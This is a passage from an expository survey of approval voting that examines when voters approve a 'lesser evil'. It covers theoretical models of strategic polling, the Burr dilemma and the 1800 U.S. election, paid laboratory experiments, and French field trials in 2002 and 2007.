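| C | {A} | {B} | {C} | 35 | 20 | 45 |

The same rankings can therefore produce a win for A, a unanimous win for B, or a win for C, who would lose to either of the others head-to-head. The ballots are sincere in all three cases and differ only in which voters approve a second candidate.

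Brams and Sanver then asked which of these results are stable, meaning that no group of voters with the same ranking can get a result they prefer by changing their ballots together. A's win is unstable because C's supporters can add B to their ballots and elect B. C's win is also unstable because A's supporters can add B, or B's supporters can add A. B's win holds even if several camps work together, which Brams and Sanver call strong stability. They prove that only a Condorcet winner can have a strongly stable outright win.

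A candidate who would lose one-to-one to every other candidate can still win an outcome that is stable only in the weaker sense. Brams and Sanver give an example with seven voters and five candidates. Three voters have the same favourite, and the other four rank that candidate last but each have a different favourite. If everyone approves only their favourite, the candidate the four rank last wins with three votes, and each of the others gets one. None of the four can prevent this alone. They would have to agree on a lesser evil, and three of them would have to approve someone other than their favourite.

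Brams and Sanver do not see this variety as a fault. They argue that voters' views about who is acceptable should count for more than the usual criteria, such as electing the Condorcet winner. If the four voters do not unite behind someone, the candidate with three votes is arguably the more acceptable choice. This argument relies on people approving the candidates they find acceptable. It is weaker if some approve a candidate they find unacceptable in order to stop another, because the totals then include votes that do not indicate acceptance.

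### What repeated polls can do

In the three-camp electorate, voters can reach an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner if they all follow the Leader Rule. The table below starts with a poll in which voters name only their favourites. The last column shows what happens if A's supporters never approve B while the other two camps follow the rule.

| Poll | Everyone follows the rule | A's supporters never approve B |
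|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 35, B 20, **C 45** | A 35, B 20, **C 45** |
| 2 | **A 55, B 55**, C 45 | **A 55**, B 20, C 45 |
| 3 | A 35, **B 65**, C 45 | A 55, **B 65**, C 45 |
| 4 | A 35, **B 55**, C 45 | A 35, **B 65**, C 45 |
| 5 | A 35, **B 55**, C 45 | A 35, B 20, **C 45** |

When everyone follows the rule, A's and B's supporters respond to C's early lead by approving both A and B, who tie. C's supporters then approve B to keep A out. They drop B once C is the only serious challenger, but by then A's supporters are approving B, and the totals stay at 55 for B, 45 for C and 35 for A.

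If A's supporters refuse to approve B, the polls never settle. B's supporters approve A to stop C, which puts A in the lead. C's supporters then approve B to stop A, which puts B in the lead. When C's supporters stop approving B, no other voters make up for the lost approvals, and C takes the lead again. Any of the three can win, depending on when the election is held. By refusing, A's supporters gain a chance of electing A that they would not otherwise have, but they also risk getting C.

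Kloeckner proves that, leaving aside exact ties, polls always settle on the Condorcet winner if there are three candidates and everyone follows the Leader Rule. This can fail with four candidates, as in his example with 6,131 voters, a Condorcet winner who narrowly beats each rival, and three rivals who beat one another in a circle by about two to one. Whenever one rival leads, the rival who would beat that leader gets approvals from about two-thirds of the voters and takes the lead. The Condorcet winner comes second every time with 51 percent. There is an equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner, but more than two-thirds of the possible starting points lead to this cycle of leaders instead.

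Brams and Fishburn had already found a polling cycle in an electorate with a Condorcet winner. As Laslier points out, however, their voters changed how they responded to the polls along the way. Kloeckner's voters follow one rule throughout.

To find out how common such failures are, Kloeckner generated 100,000 random electorates for each of several patterns of opinion, with six candidates and 20 groups of voters. Among the electorates with a Condorcet winner, he counted those in which some starting point led to a cycle or equilibrium that did not always elect that candidate. These made up at most 1.3 percent when everyone followed the Leader Rule. There were none when opinions lay along a single line, such as left to right, where he proves that the polls always settle.

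The results were worse when voters set a personal limit and never approved anyone below it. Between 3 and 15 percent of the electorates with a Condorcet winner could go wrong, with the highest rate in the left-to-right pattern that had caused no trouble before. These figures come from invented electorates and include an electorate even if only a few starting points lead to a bad result. They still suggest that strategic approval voting works less reliably when voters refuse to approve a lesser evil.

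### The Burr dilemma

Lesser-evil approvals are harder to coordinate when each of two camps wants the other to approve its candidate as the lesser evil. *The Burr dilemma in approval voting* (Nagel, 2007) named this problem after Aaron Burr, who tied with Thomas Jefferson in the 1800 presidential election.

Suppose 30 percent of voters rank A first, B second and C last, 25 percent rank B first, A second and C last, and 45 percent approve only C. The first two groups together form a majority that wants to stop C. Voters in each of these groups can approve both A and B or bullet vote for their favorite.

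| | B's camp approves both | B's camp bullet votes |
|---|---|---|
| A's camp approves both | A 55, B 55, C 45: A and B tie | A 30, B 55, C 45: B wins |
| A's camp bullet votes | A 55, B 25, C 45: A wins | A 30, B 25, C 45: C wins |

If both camps approve both candidates, they defeat C but have no say in which of their candidates wins. Either camp can then elect its favourite by bullet voting, as long as the other camp does not do the same. If both camps bullet vote, C wins. Nagel compares this to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

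Much of the pressure to bullet vote comes from the candidates, since A and B each have reason to ask some supporters to leave the other off their ballots. If one side notices and retaliates, more and more people may bullet vote. Smith and Smith quote Nagel's warning that, in the extreme case, approval voting would become ordinary single-vote balloting within the divided group.

A few defections would not elect C, because with these numbers A and B each start ten points ahead. C can win outright only if each camp withholds more than ten points from the other camp's favourite, which requires more than a third of A's camp and more than two-fifths of B's camp to bullet vote. If only one camp passes its threshold, its favourite wins.

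The outcome also depends on how C's supporters vote. In the 35/20/45 electorate, they prefer B to A and approve B when A and B are in front, which breaks the tie. In Nagel's dilemma as set out here, they approve only C, so the result depends on A's and B's camps. There are two equilibria. If everyone expects A to lead and C to come second, A's camp bullet votes, B's camp approves both A and B, and A wins by 55 to 45. If everyone expects B to lead instead, B wins by the same margin. The camps would have to agree on which candidate to expect in the lead, and each prefers its own.

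Polls might not help voters agree. In a 12-voter example from Kloeckner, three voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, A, C, one only ever approves A and five only ever approve C. If everyone begins by approving all but their last choices, A leads with 7, followed by B with 6 and C with 5. A's and B's supporters then see each other as the main threat and approve only their favorite, which puts C in front with 5 to A's 4 and B's 3. To stop C, they go back to approving both. The lead alternates between A, who is the Condorcet winner, and C, whom seven of the 12 like least, so an extra poll before the election can change who wins. In Kloeckner's larger version of the same electorate, the lead keeps alternating even if 15 percent of voters ignore each new poll.

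### The election of 1800

Under the original Constitution, each presidential elector voted for two people without saying which should be president. The candidate with the most votes became president, if a majority of electors had voted for them, and the runner-up became vice president. Nagel treats this as a variant of approval voting. Unlike voters under the modern rule, electors had to cast both votes, so an elector who wanted to withhold one from a running mate had to give it to someone else.

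In 1800, all 73 Democratic-Republican electors voted for both Jefferson and Burr. The party had meant Jefferson to be president, but the two men tied, and the House of Representatives had to choose between them. The Federalists had avoided this risk by having one elector withhold a vote from Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, so John Adams finished with 65 votes and Pinckney with 64. The House chose Jefferson in February 1801, and the Twelfth Amendment gave electors separate votes for president and vice president from 1804.

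Nagel blames the tie less on miscalculation than on a tension built into the voting rule. Smith and Smith object that the outcome he warns about did not happen. Jefferson and Burr did not retaliate against each other until both lost. They took the top two places, and Adams was defeated. Smith and Smith accept that the dilemma is real, however, and think it might have changed the result of Portugal's 1986 presidential election had voters there used approval ballots. (They favour range voting, in which voters score each candidate and can give two allies 99 and 97, for example.)

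The objection is correct about 1800. That election corresponds to the top-left cell of the table, in which the allies cooperate fully and tie, and it gives no evidence that they would otherwise have ended up in the bottom-right cell. The election of 1796 comes closer to showing how withholding votes can hurt allies. Adams won with 71 votes, but many of his electors did not vote for his running mate, Thomas Pinckney, who received 59. Jefferson, their opponent, became vice president with 68. The Federalists still won the presidency, so neither election shows two allies losing it to a third candidate.

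### Can a divided majority coordinate?

In *One Person, Many Votes*, Bouton and Castanheira (2008) reply to Nagel that his evidence does not carry over to large electorates, because the Electoral College had few voters and party discipline dictated how they voted. They argue that in a mass election, some members of a divided majority will always have reason to break a tie, and others will have reason to keep C out.

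In their model, a minority supports C and the majority is split between A and B. All majority voters want the better of the two to win, but they disagree about which it is because some have evidence that favours A and others have evidence that favours B. They value the better candidate at 1, the other at 0 and C at −1. Everyone knows they might be wrong about A and B, and the number of voters is random.

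Under these assumptions there is only one equilibrium, and in a large electorate the better candidate almost certainly wins. If too many people bullet vote, C becomes a threat, so more voters approve both A and B. If nearly everyone approves both, C falls far behind, and a bullet vote becomes more useful for choosing between A and B. The equilibrium is the point where these two effects balance.

In one of Bouton and Castanheira's examples, 40 percent of voters support C, 36 percent prefer the better majority candidate and 24 percent prefer the other, so C would win if everyone approved only their first choice. In equilibrium, 57 percent of each majority group approves both majority candidates. The better candidate gets 49.7 percent, the other gets 44.5 percent and C still gets 40 percent. If C's support is only 25 percent and the majority splits 45 to 30, nobody needs to approve both, because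 the better candidate wins anyway. Under plurality voting, the same model has at least three equilibria, and C wins in one of them if C's minority is large enough.

This answers Nagel, but it depends on voters who would change their minds if they learned more. Bouton and Castanheira use "stalwart" for a voter who dislikes B whatever the evidence, and they show that the guarantee fails if there are too many stalwarts. In their example, 55 percent of voters always prefer A, 5 percent always prefer B and 40 percent support C. In one equilibrium, all of A's supporters also approve B to stop C, while B's supporters approve only B, so B wins with 60 percent approval to A's 55.

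A small share of stalwarts in the electorate can produce a second equilibrium. Bouton and Castanheira's formula gives a limit for one candidate's stalwarts of about 13 percent of the electorate when C has 25 percent support, about 2 percent when C has 40 percent, and half a percent when C has 45 percent, as in the Burr example. Bouton and Castanheira expect stalwarts to be rare, because A and B should be similar if they appeal to the same bloc. But a voter who regards B as a lesser evil may well be a stalwart, and the limit is lowest when C is strongest, which is also when lesser-evil approvals matter most.

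In *Voter coordination in elections* (2023), Durand, Macé and Núñez drop the assumption that information divides the majority. Their voters have fixed preferences, of any strength, among three candidates. The number of voters is again random, and the model accounts for the way ballots approving both A and B make those candidates' totals rise and fall together. Durand and colleagues prove that if all six possible rankings occur in the electorate and there is a Condorcet winner, at least one equilibrium elects that candidate.

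Other equilibria may exist, so they also simulated 10,000 election campaigns, each starting with a random electorate and a random first poll. After each new poll, some voters chose the best ballot given all the polls so far. When there was a Condorcet winner, approval voting elected that candidate 99.96 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for plurality. Plurality did worse because voters who had abandoned a candidate after the first poll never returned to that candidate. When there was no Condorcet winner, the approval polls settled in only 19.3 percent of cases, in line with Laslier's result.

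Unlike Laslier's voters, about a third of the voters in the simulations had to consider how much they liked their second choice before deciding whether to approve that candidate. Thirty-two percent of voters approved two candidates and the rest approved only one, so fairly few second approvals were usually enough.

The winner was also nearly always the only candidate approved by more than half the voters. Durand and colleagues think this would make the result look legitimate. But B has majority approval in the 35/20/45 electorate, and most of those approvals can come from people who dislike B.

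Durand and colleagues also had some voters bullet vote regardless of the polls. Approval voting still elected the Condorcet winner clearly more often than plurality did when half the electorate voted this way. However, these voters were a share of the whole electorate, and the Burr dilemma is hardest to escape when one entire camp, C's, never approves anyone else, because A's and B's supporters then get no help in choosing between their candidates.

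## Laboratory experiments with paid voters

Real approval ballots do not show whether a voter approved a second candidate to keep out a worse one. Experimenters get round this by setting voters' preferences with cash. They assign each participant a payment for each candidate's victory, then hold an election. Someone who earns $1.60 if Orange wins, $1.20 if Green wins and 30 cents if Blue wins is known to prefer Orange, then Green, then Blue.

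Even when the payoffs are known, a second approval may not be strategic, since a participant might mark Green simply because $1.20 is decent money. But the payoffs stay fixed while Blue's chances of winning vary, so if participants mark Green more often when Blue is ahead, the reason cannot be that they like Green more.

### Orange, Green and Blue

*An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues, 1996) reports an experiment with a divided majority much like the one in Nagel's Burr dilemma. The team included Myerson and Weber, who had published their framework for pivot probabilities three years earlier. Students at the University of Iowa voted in groups of 14, with these payoffs:

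| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Orange supporters | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 Green supporters | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 Blue supporters | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue would lose to either rival by eight votes to six. Each group held eight elections in a row with the same payoffs and saw the vote totals after each one. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups and roles. One session of 28 people used approval voting without polls, and another used it with a non-binding poll before every election. Each of these sessions held 48 elections. Other sessions used plurality voting and Borda's rule.

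An Orange supporter who also votes for Green gains 90 cents if the extra vote elects Green instead of Blue, and loses 40 cents if it elects Green instead of Orange. The extra vote is therefore worth casting when a tie between Green and Blue is more than 4/9 as likely as a tie between Orange and Green. If all eight majority voters vote only for their favorite and Blue's supporters vote for Blue, Blue wins with six votes, while Orange and Green get four each. If half of the Orange supporters also vote for Green and half of the Green supporters also vote for Orange, all three candidates get six votes.

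The actual voters came close to that balance. In the session without polls, majority voters marked both of their candidates on 46.4 percent of ballots and only their favourite on 40.6 percent. With polls, they marked both on 36.5 percent and only their favourite on 56.5 percent. The remaining ballots, such as those left blank or marked for Blue, could not have been anyone's best choice in a single election. Most races were close. Without polls, the first, second and third candidates averaged 38, 33 and 29 percent of the votes cast.

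Forsythe and colleagues found that majority voters approved their second choice as well as their first significantly more often when Blue had led the preceding poll, or the preceding election if there were no polls, than when Blue had been behind. This is lesser-evil approval in the instrumental sense, because voters responded to the threat from Blue while their payoffs gave them no new reason to like their second choice.

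Blue still won some of the time under every rule. In the table, a two-way tie counts as half a win and a three-way tie as a third of a win.

| Rule | Blue's wins without polls | Blue's wins with polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.0% | 19.8% |
| Approval | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Borda | 9.7% | 11.1% |

Blue won five to seven percentage points less often under approval voting than under plurality, a modest gap that rests on one session of each kind. Forsythe and colleagues pooled approval voting with Borda's rule, which did better, but the difference from plurality still fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). Blue never won an approval election by more than one vote, but won three of the 48 plurality elections with polls by two or more.

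Under plurality, majority voters gave their only vote to their second choice on about 37 percent of ballots. In the approval session with polls, majority voters marked their second choice as well as their favourite almost exactly as often. The plurality groups usually settled on either Orange or Green, so the third-place candidate averaged only 10 percent of the vote. The approval groups had less need to settle on one candidate, and the winner changed more often between elections.

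Voters on both sides seem to have answered the approval polls strategically. Orange supporters had a reason to make Blue look dangerous, because Green supporters would then be more likely to approve Orange as well, while Blue supporters wanted their candidate to look harmless. Nearly a quarter of the majority voters' poll responses and about half of the Blue supporters' responses would have made no sense as votes.

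Blue led five of these polls but lost four of the elections that followed and tied the other. Overall, 43 polls had a single leader, who won the next election outright only 23 times. Under the Leader Rule, voters respond to the expected winner, but in a group of 14 their response can easily change who wins.

### A compromise as everyone's second choice

Orange and Green supporters could stop Blue only by helping each other's favourite. Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, gave the majority another option, a compromise candidate who was everybody's second choice. Each group had seven voters and four candidates. Three voters favoured a minority candidate. The other four ranked that candidate last and were split evenly between two favourites of their own. Each voter earned 100 units if their favourite won, 80 for the compromise, 60 for their third choice and 40 for their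 last, with 100 units worth 60 euro cents.

The compromise candidate would beat any rival head-to-head but would not easily win an approval election. If the three minority voters approve only their favorite, that candidate has three approvals, and the compromise wins outright only if all four majority voters approve it.

Across 12 sessions, 336 people took part. Some knew the payoffs of everyone in their group, while others knew only their own payoffs and the results of past elections.

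| Rule and information | Compromise won | Minority candidate won |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, all payoffs known | 75% | 17% |
| Approval, own payoffs only | 62% | 24% |
| Plurality, all payoffs known | 54% | 35% |
| Plurality, own payoffs only | 9% | 47% |
| Borda, all payoffs known | 73% | 7% |
| Borda, own payoffs only | 72% | 9% |

Plurality voters who knew only their own payoffs had little chance of discovering the compromise. Most began by voting for their favourites, so the compromise got hardly any votes and nobody had reason to think it could win. Under approval voting, second approvals made its support visible. When voters knew all the payoffs, the advantage of approval voting mostly disappeared with practice. In the last round, the compromise won 79 percent of approval elections and 75 percent of plurality elections.

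Majority voters marked exactly their top two candidates on 45 to 54 percent of approval ballots, depending on their role and what they knew. Minority voters did so on about 30 percent and usually bullet voted instead. Granic reports that these choices depended on the state of the race. Majority voters often marked the compromise when its main rival was the minority candidate. When one of the majority's own favourites challenged the compromise for first place, majority voters tended to drop the compromise and mark only their favourite. Minority voters then added the compromise to keep out a candidate they liked less.

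Voters approved their second choice more often when their worst candidate was a threat, and less often when their second choice became their favourite's main rival. A voter who compares pivot probabilities should make both changes. The compromise candidate's winning totals came from two groups of voters who feared different candidates.

People may also approve a compromise because they think it is fair. *Voting for Compromises* compared voting rules in electorates of different sizes, in three experiments with 5,820 participants in total. Plurality voting and rank-order systems often selected selfish options, while approval voting and the Borda count favoured equal or efficient ones and avoided extreme outcomes. These results support approval voting's reputation for electing compromises, but they are weaker evidence of defensive voting, because a fair-minded voter might approve the same option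 even if no disliked option were likely to win.

### Making the minority larger

In the first two experiments, the threat from the worst candidate depended on how the participants voted. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, varied that threat directly. They tested a version of Bouton and Castanheira's model in which private clues divide the majority. Majority voters earn the most if the better of their two candidates wins, less if the other does, and nothing if the minority candidate wins.

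The minority is a fixed block of votes, more than half the size of the majority but too small to win if the majority unites. With 12 majority voters, for instance, the block would have between 7 and 10 votes. The larger the block, the less the majority can split its votes without losing.

Participants approved both majority candidates more often when the minority was larger, as the model predicts, but less often than it predicts. Many always marked both candidates, and many others always marked only the one their clue favoured. Double approvals rose mainly because the number of participants in each of these groups changed. Bouton and colleagues found that an equilibrium in which voters with the same clue can follow different strategies fits the observed level of double approvals much better than their original equilibrium, in which all such voters follow the same strategy.

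Under plurality, all groups facing a large minority ignored their clues and united behind one candidate, who might be the worse of the two. Under approval voting, majority voters did not have to choose between using their clues and uniting against the minority. They earned more than under plurality in every treatment, close to what a planner who could see all the clues would have achieved.

These experiments show clearly how voters respond to the threat, because the experimenters controlled the threat. However, the second candidate is a poor stand-in for a lesser evil, because voters approve both candidates partly in case their clue is misleading.

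### Five candidates on a line

With three candidates, a voter has only one approval to decide on. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, made the decision harder by placing five candidates at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. They also gave each voter a position on the line, and paid each voter 20 euros minus the distance between that position and the winner's. Six sessions in Paris included approval voting. In each, 21 people, one at every position, voted four times in a row and saw the scores after each vote.

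A voter at position 20 would earn 19 euros if the far-right candidate won, 14 for the moderate right, 10 for the centrist and 6 for the moderate left. For this voter, the centrist can be a lesser evil. If the centrist leads, the voter should approve the centrist under the Leader Rule when the moderate left is second, but not when the moderate right is.

Van der Straeten and colleagues used that rule to predict whether each voter would mark each candidate, assuming that voters correctly foresaw how the others would vote. The rule gave a definite prediction for 2,386 of the 2,520 possible marks, and 2,082 of those predictions, or 87 percent, were correct. These figures count individual marks, so the share of whole ballots it predicted correctly could be much lower.

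| | Voter approved | Voter did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicted approval | 773 | 199 |
| Rule predicted no approval | 105 | 1,309 |

Of these marks, 63 percent were blanks, so a prediction that nobody would approve any candidate would have been right 63 percent of the time. The Leader Rule is much more accurate, though voters withheld a fifth of the approvals it prescribed and gave only 7 percent of those it excluded. As in the divided-majority experiment with private clues, people approved fewer candidates than the strategic model predicted.

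Sincere voting cannot be scored this way because it allowed most of these voters six different ballots, including a blank one and one that approved everybody. Voters approved a candidate while leaving out another they preferred in 78 of 5,040 pairs of candidates, or about 1.5 percent. Nearly everyone voted sincerely in Brams and Fishburn's sense, and most of them also followed a strategic rule.

The centrist, who was the Condorcet winner, won 19 of the 24 approval elections, about half of the plurality elections, and none of the 16 elections held under a ranked system with transferred votes. In a 2013 talk, *Utilitarian and Approval Voting*, Laslier, Baujard and colleagues looked only at the last two elections in each series. The centrist won all of those held under approval voting and two-thirds of those in which voters graded candidates 2, 1 or 0.

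This experiment provides only indirect evidence about threats. The rule's recommendations depend on which candidates are first and second, so its success suggests that voters paid attention to the race. But the centrist led most of the time, so there were few chances to see what voters did when the leader changed. Van der Straeten and colleagues suspected that any simple rule based on which candidates could win would have made similar predictions.

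They also concluded that people vote strategically when the reasoning is easy and fall back on simpler habits when it is not. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, found a more complicated ranking of the rules. She analysed voters by how many steps ahead they reasoned about one another. Plurality produced the most best responses and the most sincere votes, and the Borda count produced the fewest of both, with approval voting in between. Both rates can be high together because a best response is often also a sincere vote. Her ranking concerns strategic skill in general and does not show whether voters approved a second candidate more often when their worst candidate was stronger.

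### Voting before all the votes are in

The participants in these experiments could learn from repeated elections. In *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020) instead gave 104 people recruited online a series of unrelated elections. Each person saw how many votes five candidates had so far, what each candidate would pay them, and whether zero, one or three other voters had yet to vote. Participants received $1 for taking part and a bonus of up to $8 that depended on the results.

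In one of the elections, a win by the favourite would pay the voter 25 cents, and a win by the worst candidate would cost the voter a dollar. Two other candidates would pay 10 and 5 cents, and a neutral candidate would pay nothing. The favourite, the neutral candidate and the worst candidate were tied on four votes each, and the other two had three each.

If no other votes are missing, marking the favourite is enough to win. If three are missing, the worst candidate could still win, and Scheuerman and colleagues calculate that the best ballot then marks every candidate except the worst one. The voter gains nothing if the neutral candidate wins, but approving that candidate too makes a loss less likely.

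With one seat to fill, six of the 104 participants (6 percent) cast this ballot when no votes were missing, five when one was missing, and 18 (17 percent) when three were missing. Defensive approvals therefore rose with the danger, but most participants still did not use the best ballot. With three votes missing, 31 percent marked only the three candidates who would pay them something, and 23 percent marked only their favourite.

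The participants then voted in elections with two or three winners, where a second approval has a different meaning because the favourite and the second choice can both win. Many seem to have marked as many names as there were seats. In the election with the feared candidate, 38 percent marked one name when there was one seat, 40 percent marked two when there were two, and 54 percent marked three when there were three. With three seats, it was always best to mark everyone except the worst candidate, but only 20 percent did so.

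Across all the scenarios, only about a quarter of the ballots in single-winner elections gave the voter the highest expected payment. Over half marked only the top one, two or three candidates whose victory would earn the voter money. People who vote this way can end up stopping a bad candidate, but only if the candidate best placed to do it is among the few they like.

### Less profitable, but not repugnant

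Every study that tracked changes in the threat found more defensive approvals when the threat grew. The size of the increase is harder to apply to real elections, partly because the second choices in the experiments were very attractive. The table rates each second choice on a scale where the worst candidate is 0 and the favourite is 10. For the online experiment, it rates the neutral candidate, because that is the one voters were reluctant to approve.

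| Experiment | Favourite, second choice, worst | Second choice on the scale | How many times likelier its tie with the worst must be than its tie with the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe and colleagues | $1.60, $1.20, $0.30 | 6.9 | 4/9 |
| Granic | 100, 80, 40 units | 6.7 | 1/2 |
| Scheuerman and colleagues | $0.25, $0, −$1.00 | 8.0 | 1/4 |

All three are above the midpoint, so even a voter who thought every tie equally likely would have had good reason to approve them. None of these experiments showed how people treat a second choice below the midpoint, such as a B rated 3.

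Participants in the online experiment had the strongest financial reason to cast a defensive approval, but they did so least often. They couldn't learn from repeated rounds and faced a harder calculation, which may explain much of the difference. But the candidate they didn't approve was also the only one of the three who would pay them nothing. Some people may feel that a candidate has to earn their approval, even in an experiment where the candidates are only letters on a screen.

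Small groups also make strategic voting more rewarding. With 7, 14 or 21 voters, one ballot often decides the result, and the same people can vote again a few minutes later. Laslier and colleagues acknowledged the objection that the experimenters in their laboratory work had done all they could to make participants strategic, "in particular by paying them".

Payment also removes most of the expressive complaint. Participants voted anonymously for colours and letters, and nobody outside the room would read the totals as a sign of public support. Forsythe and colleagues told voters they could "cast one vote each for as many candidates as you wish", rather than asking whom they approved of. An Orange supporter earned 40 cents less if Green won than if Orange won, and had no other reason to object to Green. A voter who finds B's views or conduct intolerable may refuse to mark B whatever the benefit,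 and the payments did not represent that kind of objection.

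## Field experiments during French presidential elections

Since 2002, French researchers have run trials on the day of presidential elections. They set up a second polling station beside the official one and invited people who had just voted to fill in an approval ballot for the same candidates. The strengths and weaknesses of these trials are nearly the opposite of those of laboratory experiments, because the voters had real favourites and fears but their approval ballots could not affect the result.

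### Gy-les-Nonains and Orsay, 2002

France elects its president in two rounds. Voters name one candidate in the first round, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two go on to a runoff. On 21 April 2002, the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, led a first-round field of 16 with 19.9 percent. Polls had led people to expect a runoff between Chirac and Lionel Jospin, the Socialist prime minister. Instead, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front came second with 16.9 percent to Jospin's 16.2. Chirac then won the runoff with 82.2 percent.

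On the day of that first round, Michel Balinski, Rida Laraki, Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tested approval voting at six polling stations. One was the only station in the village of Gy-les-Nonains, and the other five were in Orsay, a university town near Paris. The team had written to every registered voter a week earlier to explain the rule. Baujard and Igersheim reproduce the ballot in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*. It listed the 16 names beside an empty column. The instructions used the term voting "by assent", but voters only had to put crosses beside as many names as they liked. The instructions also explained that the candidate with the most crosses would win.

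Laslier (2009), in *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections*, argues for factual wording of this kind. He thinks a ballot should explain what the marks do and leave voters to decide what they mean. His reason, which applies directly to lesser-evil approvals, is that someone may want to give points to a candidate they do not value much and has every right to do so.

Of the 3,346 people who voted at these stations, 2,597 took part in the trial, including 92 percent of those in Gy and 76 percent in Orsay. They cast 2,587 valid ballots, with an average of 3.15 approvals. Bullet votes, which approve a single candidate, made up 11 percent. Most participants therefore approved several candidates, but these did not necessarily include a lesser evil, since in a field of 16 a left-wing voter could approve three candidates who were all on the left.

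The raw totals do not represent France as a whole well, partly because many of Le Pen's voters did not take part in the trial. At one Orsay polling station, where two-thirds of voters took part, Le Pen received 88 official votes but only 63 approvals. In Gy, where nearly everyone took part, he received 76 official votes and 119 approvals.

To correct for this, Laslier and Van der Straeten built a model that links approvals to official votes. It gives each candidate a number, called a lever, for how well that candidate turns approvals into votes. If someone approves several candidates, the probability that they voted for a particular one is that candidate's lever divided by the sum of the levers of everyone they approved. Chirac's lever is 1 and Le Pen's is 1.16, so a person who approved only those two would have voted for Le Pen with a probability of 1.16/2.16, or 54 percent. From the model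 and the official national results, Laslier reports these estimates for the leading candidates:

| Candidate | Official first round | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Jacques Chirac (conservative) | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| Lionel Jospin (Socialist) | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| François Bayrou (centrist) | 6.8% | 27.1% |
| Jean-Pierre Chevènement (independent left) | 5.3% | 22.4% |
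| Noël Mamère (Green) | 5.2% | 24.3% |

Chirac stays first, while Le Pen drops from second to fourth. The order below Jospin is uncertain, because Bayrou, Le Pen and Mamère are within three points of each other and the estimates extrapolate from six polling stations to the whole country. Laslier calls the method "far from being totally satisfactory" with so few stations.

The results from Gy need less correction because so few of its voters stayed away. In the village, 139 people approved Chirac, and 51 of them also approved Le Pen. Baujard and Igersheim point out that these 51 could be Chirac voters who also approved Le Pen or Le Pen voters who also approved Chirac. The ballots did not record the official vote, and the model is little help in separating the two groups because under it, someone who approved only these two candidates is almost equally likely to have voted for either.

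Even the official vote would not show why any of the 51 approved both Le Pen and Chirac, since voters with different motives would have marked the same two crosses on the approval ballot. One might have liked both men. Another might have favoured Le Pen and disliked Chirac, but approved Chirac to keep out Jospin. This would have been an ordinary lesser-evil approval, as the polls pointed to a contest between Chirac and Jospin.

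### Approvals and grades on one sheet, 2007

On 22 April 2007, Baujard and Igersheim ran a similar trial in which participants voted in two ways on the same ballot paper. They circled the names of the candidates they approved, and they also graded each of the 12 candidates 2, 1 or 0, with the highest total winning. The grades give some idea of how people felt about the candidates they approved. The trial took place at six polling stations in Louvigny in Normandy, Cigné in the Loire region and Illkirch-Graffenstaden in Alsace. About 62 percent of the people who voted there took part, and they cast 2,813 valid ballots.

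Baujard and Igersheim expected voters to give a 2 to candidates they preferred or approved of, a 1 to those they found acceptable, and a 0 to those they rejected or were indifferent to. They had considered grades of 1, 0 and −1, which would have separated acceptable candidates from rejected ones more clearly. But they thought it natural to count a missing grade as 0, and on that scale a candidate nobody had heard of could have finished ahead of one whom many people disliked. On the scale they chose, a missing grade counted as 0, the lowest grade. This removed the advantage for unknown candidates, but it means a 0 does not always indicate dislike.

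Participants approved 2.23 candidates on average, fewer than in 2002, and 26 percent cast bullet votes. Many of these went to Nicolas Sarkozy, the only candidate of the mainstream right. Sarkozy won the official first round with 31.2 percent, ahead of the Socialist Ségolène Royal with 25.9 and Bayrou with 18.8. After a correction like the one for 2002, the estimated national approvals reversed that order, with 42.8 percent for Bayrou, 41.6 for Royal and 35.9 for Sarkozy. Jean-Marie Le Pen fell from fourth in the official vote to seventh in estimated approvals.

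Approval voting might therefore have elected Bayrou, a centrist whom the official rule eliminated, although his estimated lead over Royal was barely a point. Of the 1,340 participants who approved him, many also approved his main rivals: 588 approved Sarkozy and 577 approved Royal. Participants may have approved Bayrou because they liked him or because they feared another candidate.

The grades help distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how many participants approved each candidate and what grades those participants gave. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows the share of each candidate's middle grades that came with an approval.

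| Candidate | Approvals | With a 2 | With a 1 | With a 0 | Middle grades that came with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 1,340 | 68% | 29% | 3% | 39% |
| Sarkozy | 1,216 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 39% |
| Royal | 1,176 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 39% |
| Besancenot | 637 | 54% | 43% | 3% | 33% |
| Voynet | 456 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 23% |
| Le Pen | 312 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 36% |
| Bové | 309 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
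| Laguiller | 250 | 47% | 49% | 5% | 17% |
| De Villiers | 242 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 23% |
| Buffet | 198 | 42% | 53% | 6% | 16% |
| Nihous | 91 | 45% | 46% | 9% | 15% |
| Schivardi | 38 | 38% | 46% | 16% | 7% |

#### Approvals with the lowest grade

The nearest sign of a lesser-evil approval in these data is a participant approving a candidate they had graded 0, the worst available grade. This happened in 2 to 3 percent of the approvals for Bayrou, Sarkozy and Royal (about 90 of 3,732), and in about 215 of the 6,265 approvals across all 12 candidates.

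Even these small numbers probably include approvals of other kinds. Some participants may have given a 0 to a candidate they knew little about. Baujard and Igersheim also counted 45 ballots with no grades. Ten of these had no approvals either, so the other 35 people must have approved candidates without grading them. If the table treats missing grades as zeros, as the counting rule did, these 35 ballots could account for about 80 of the 215 cases.

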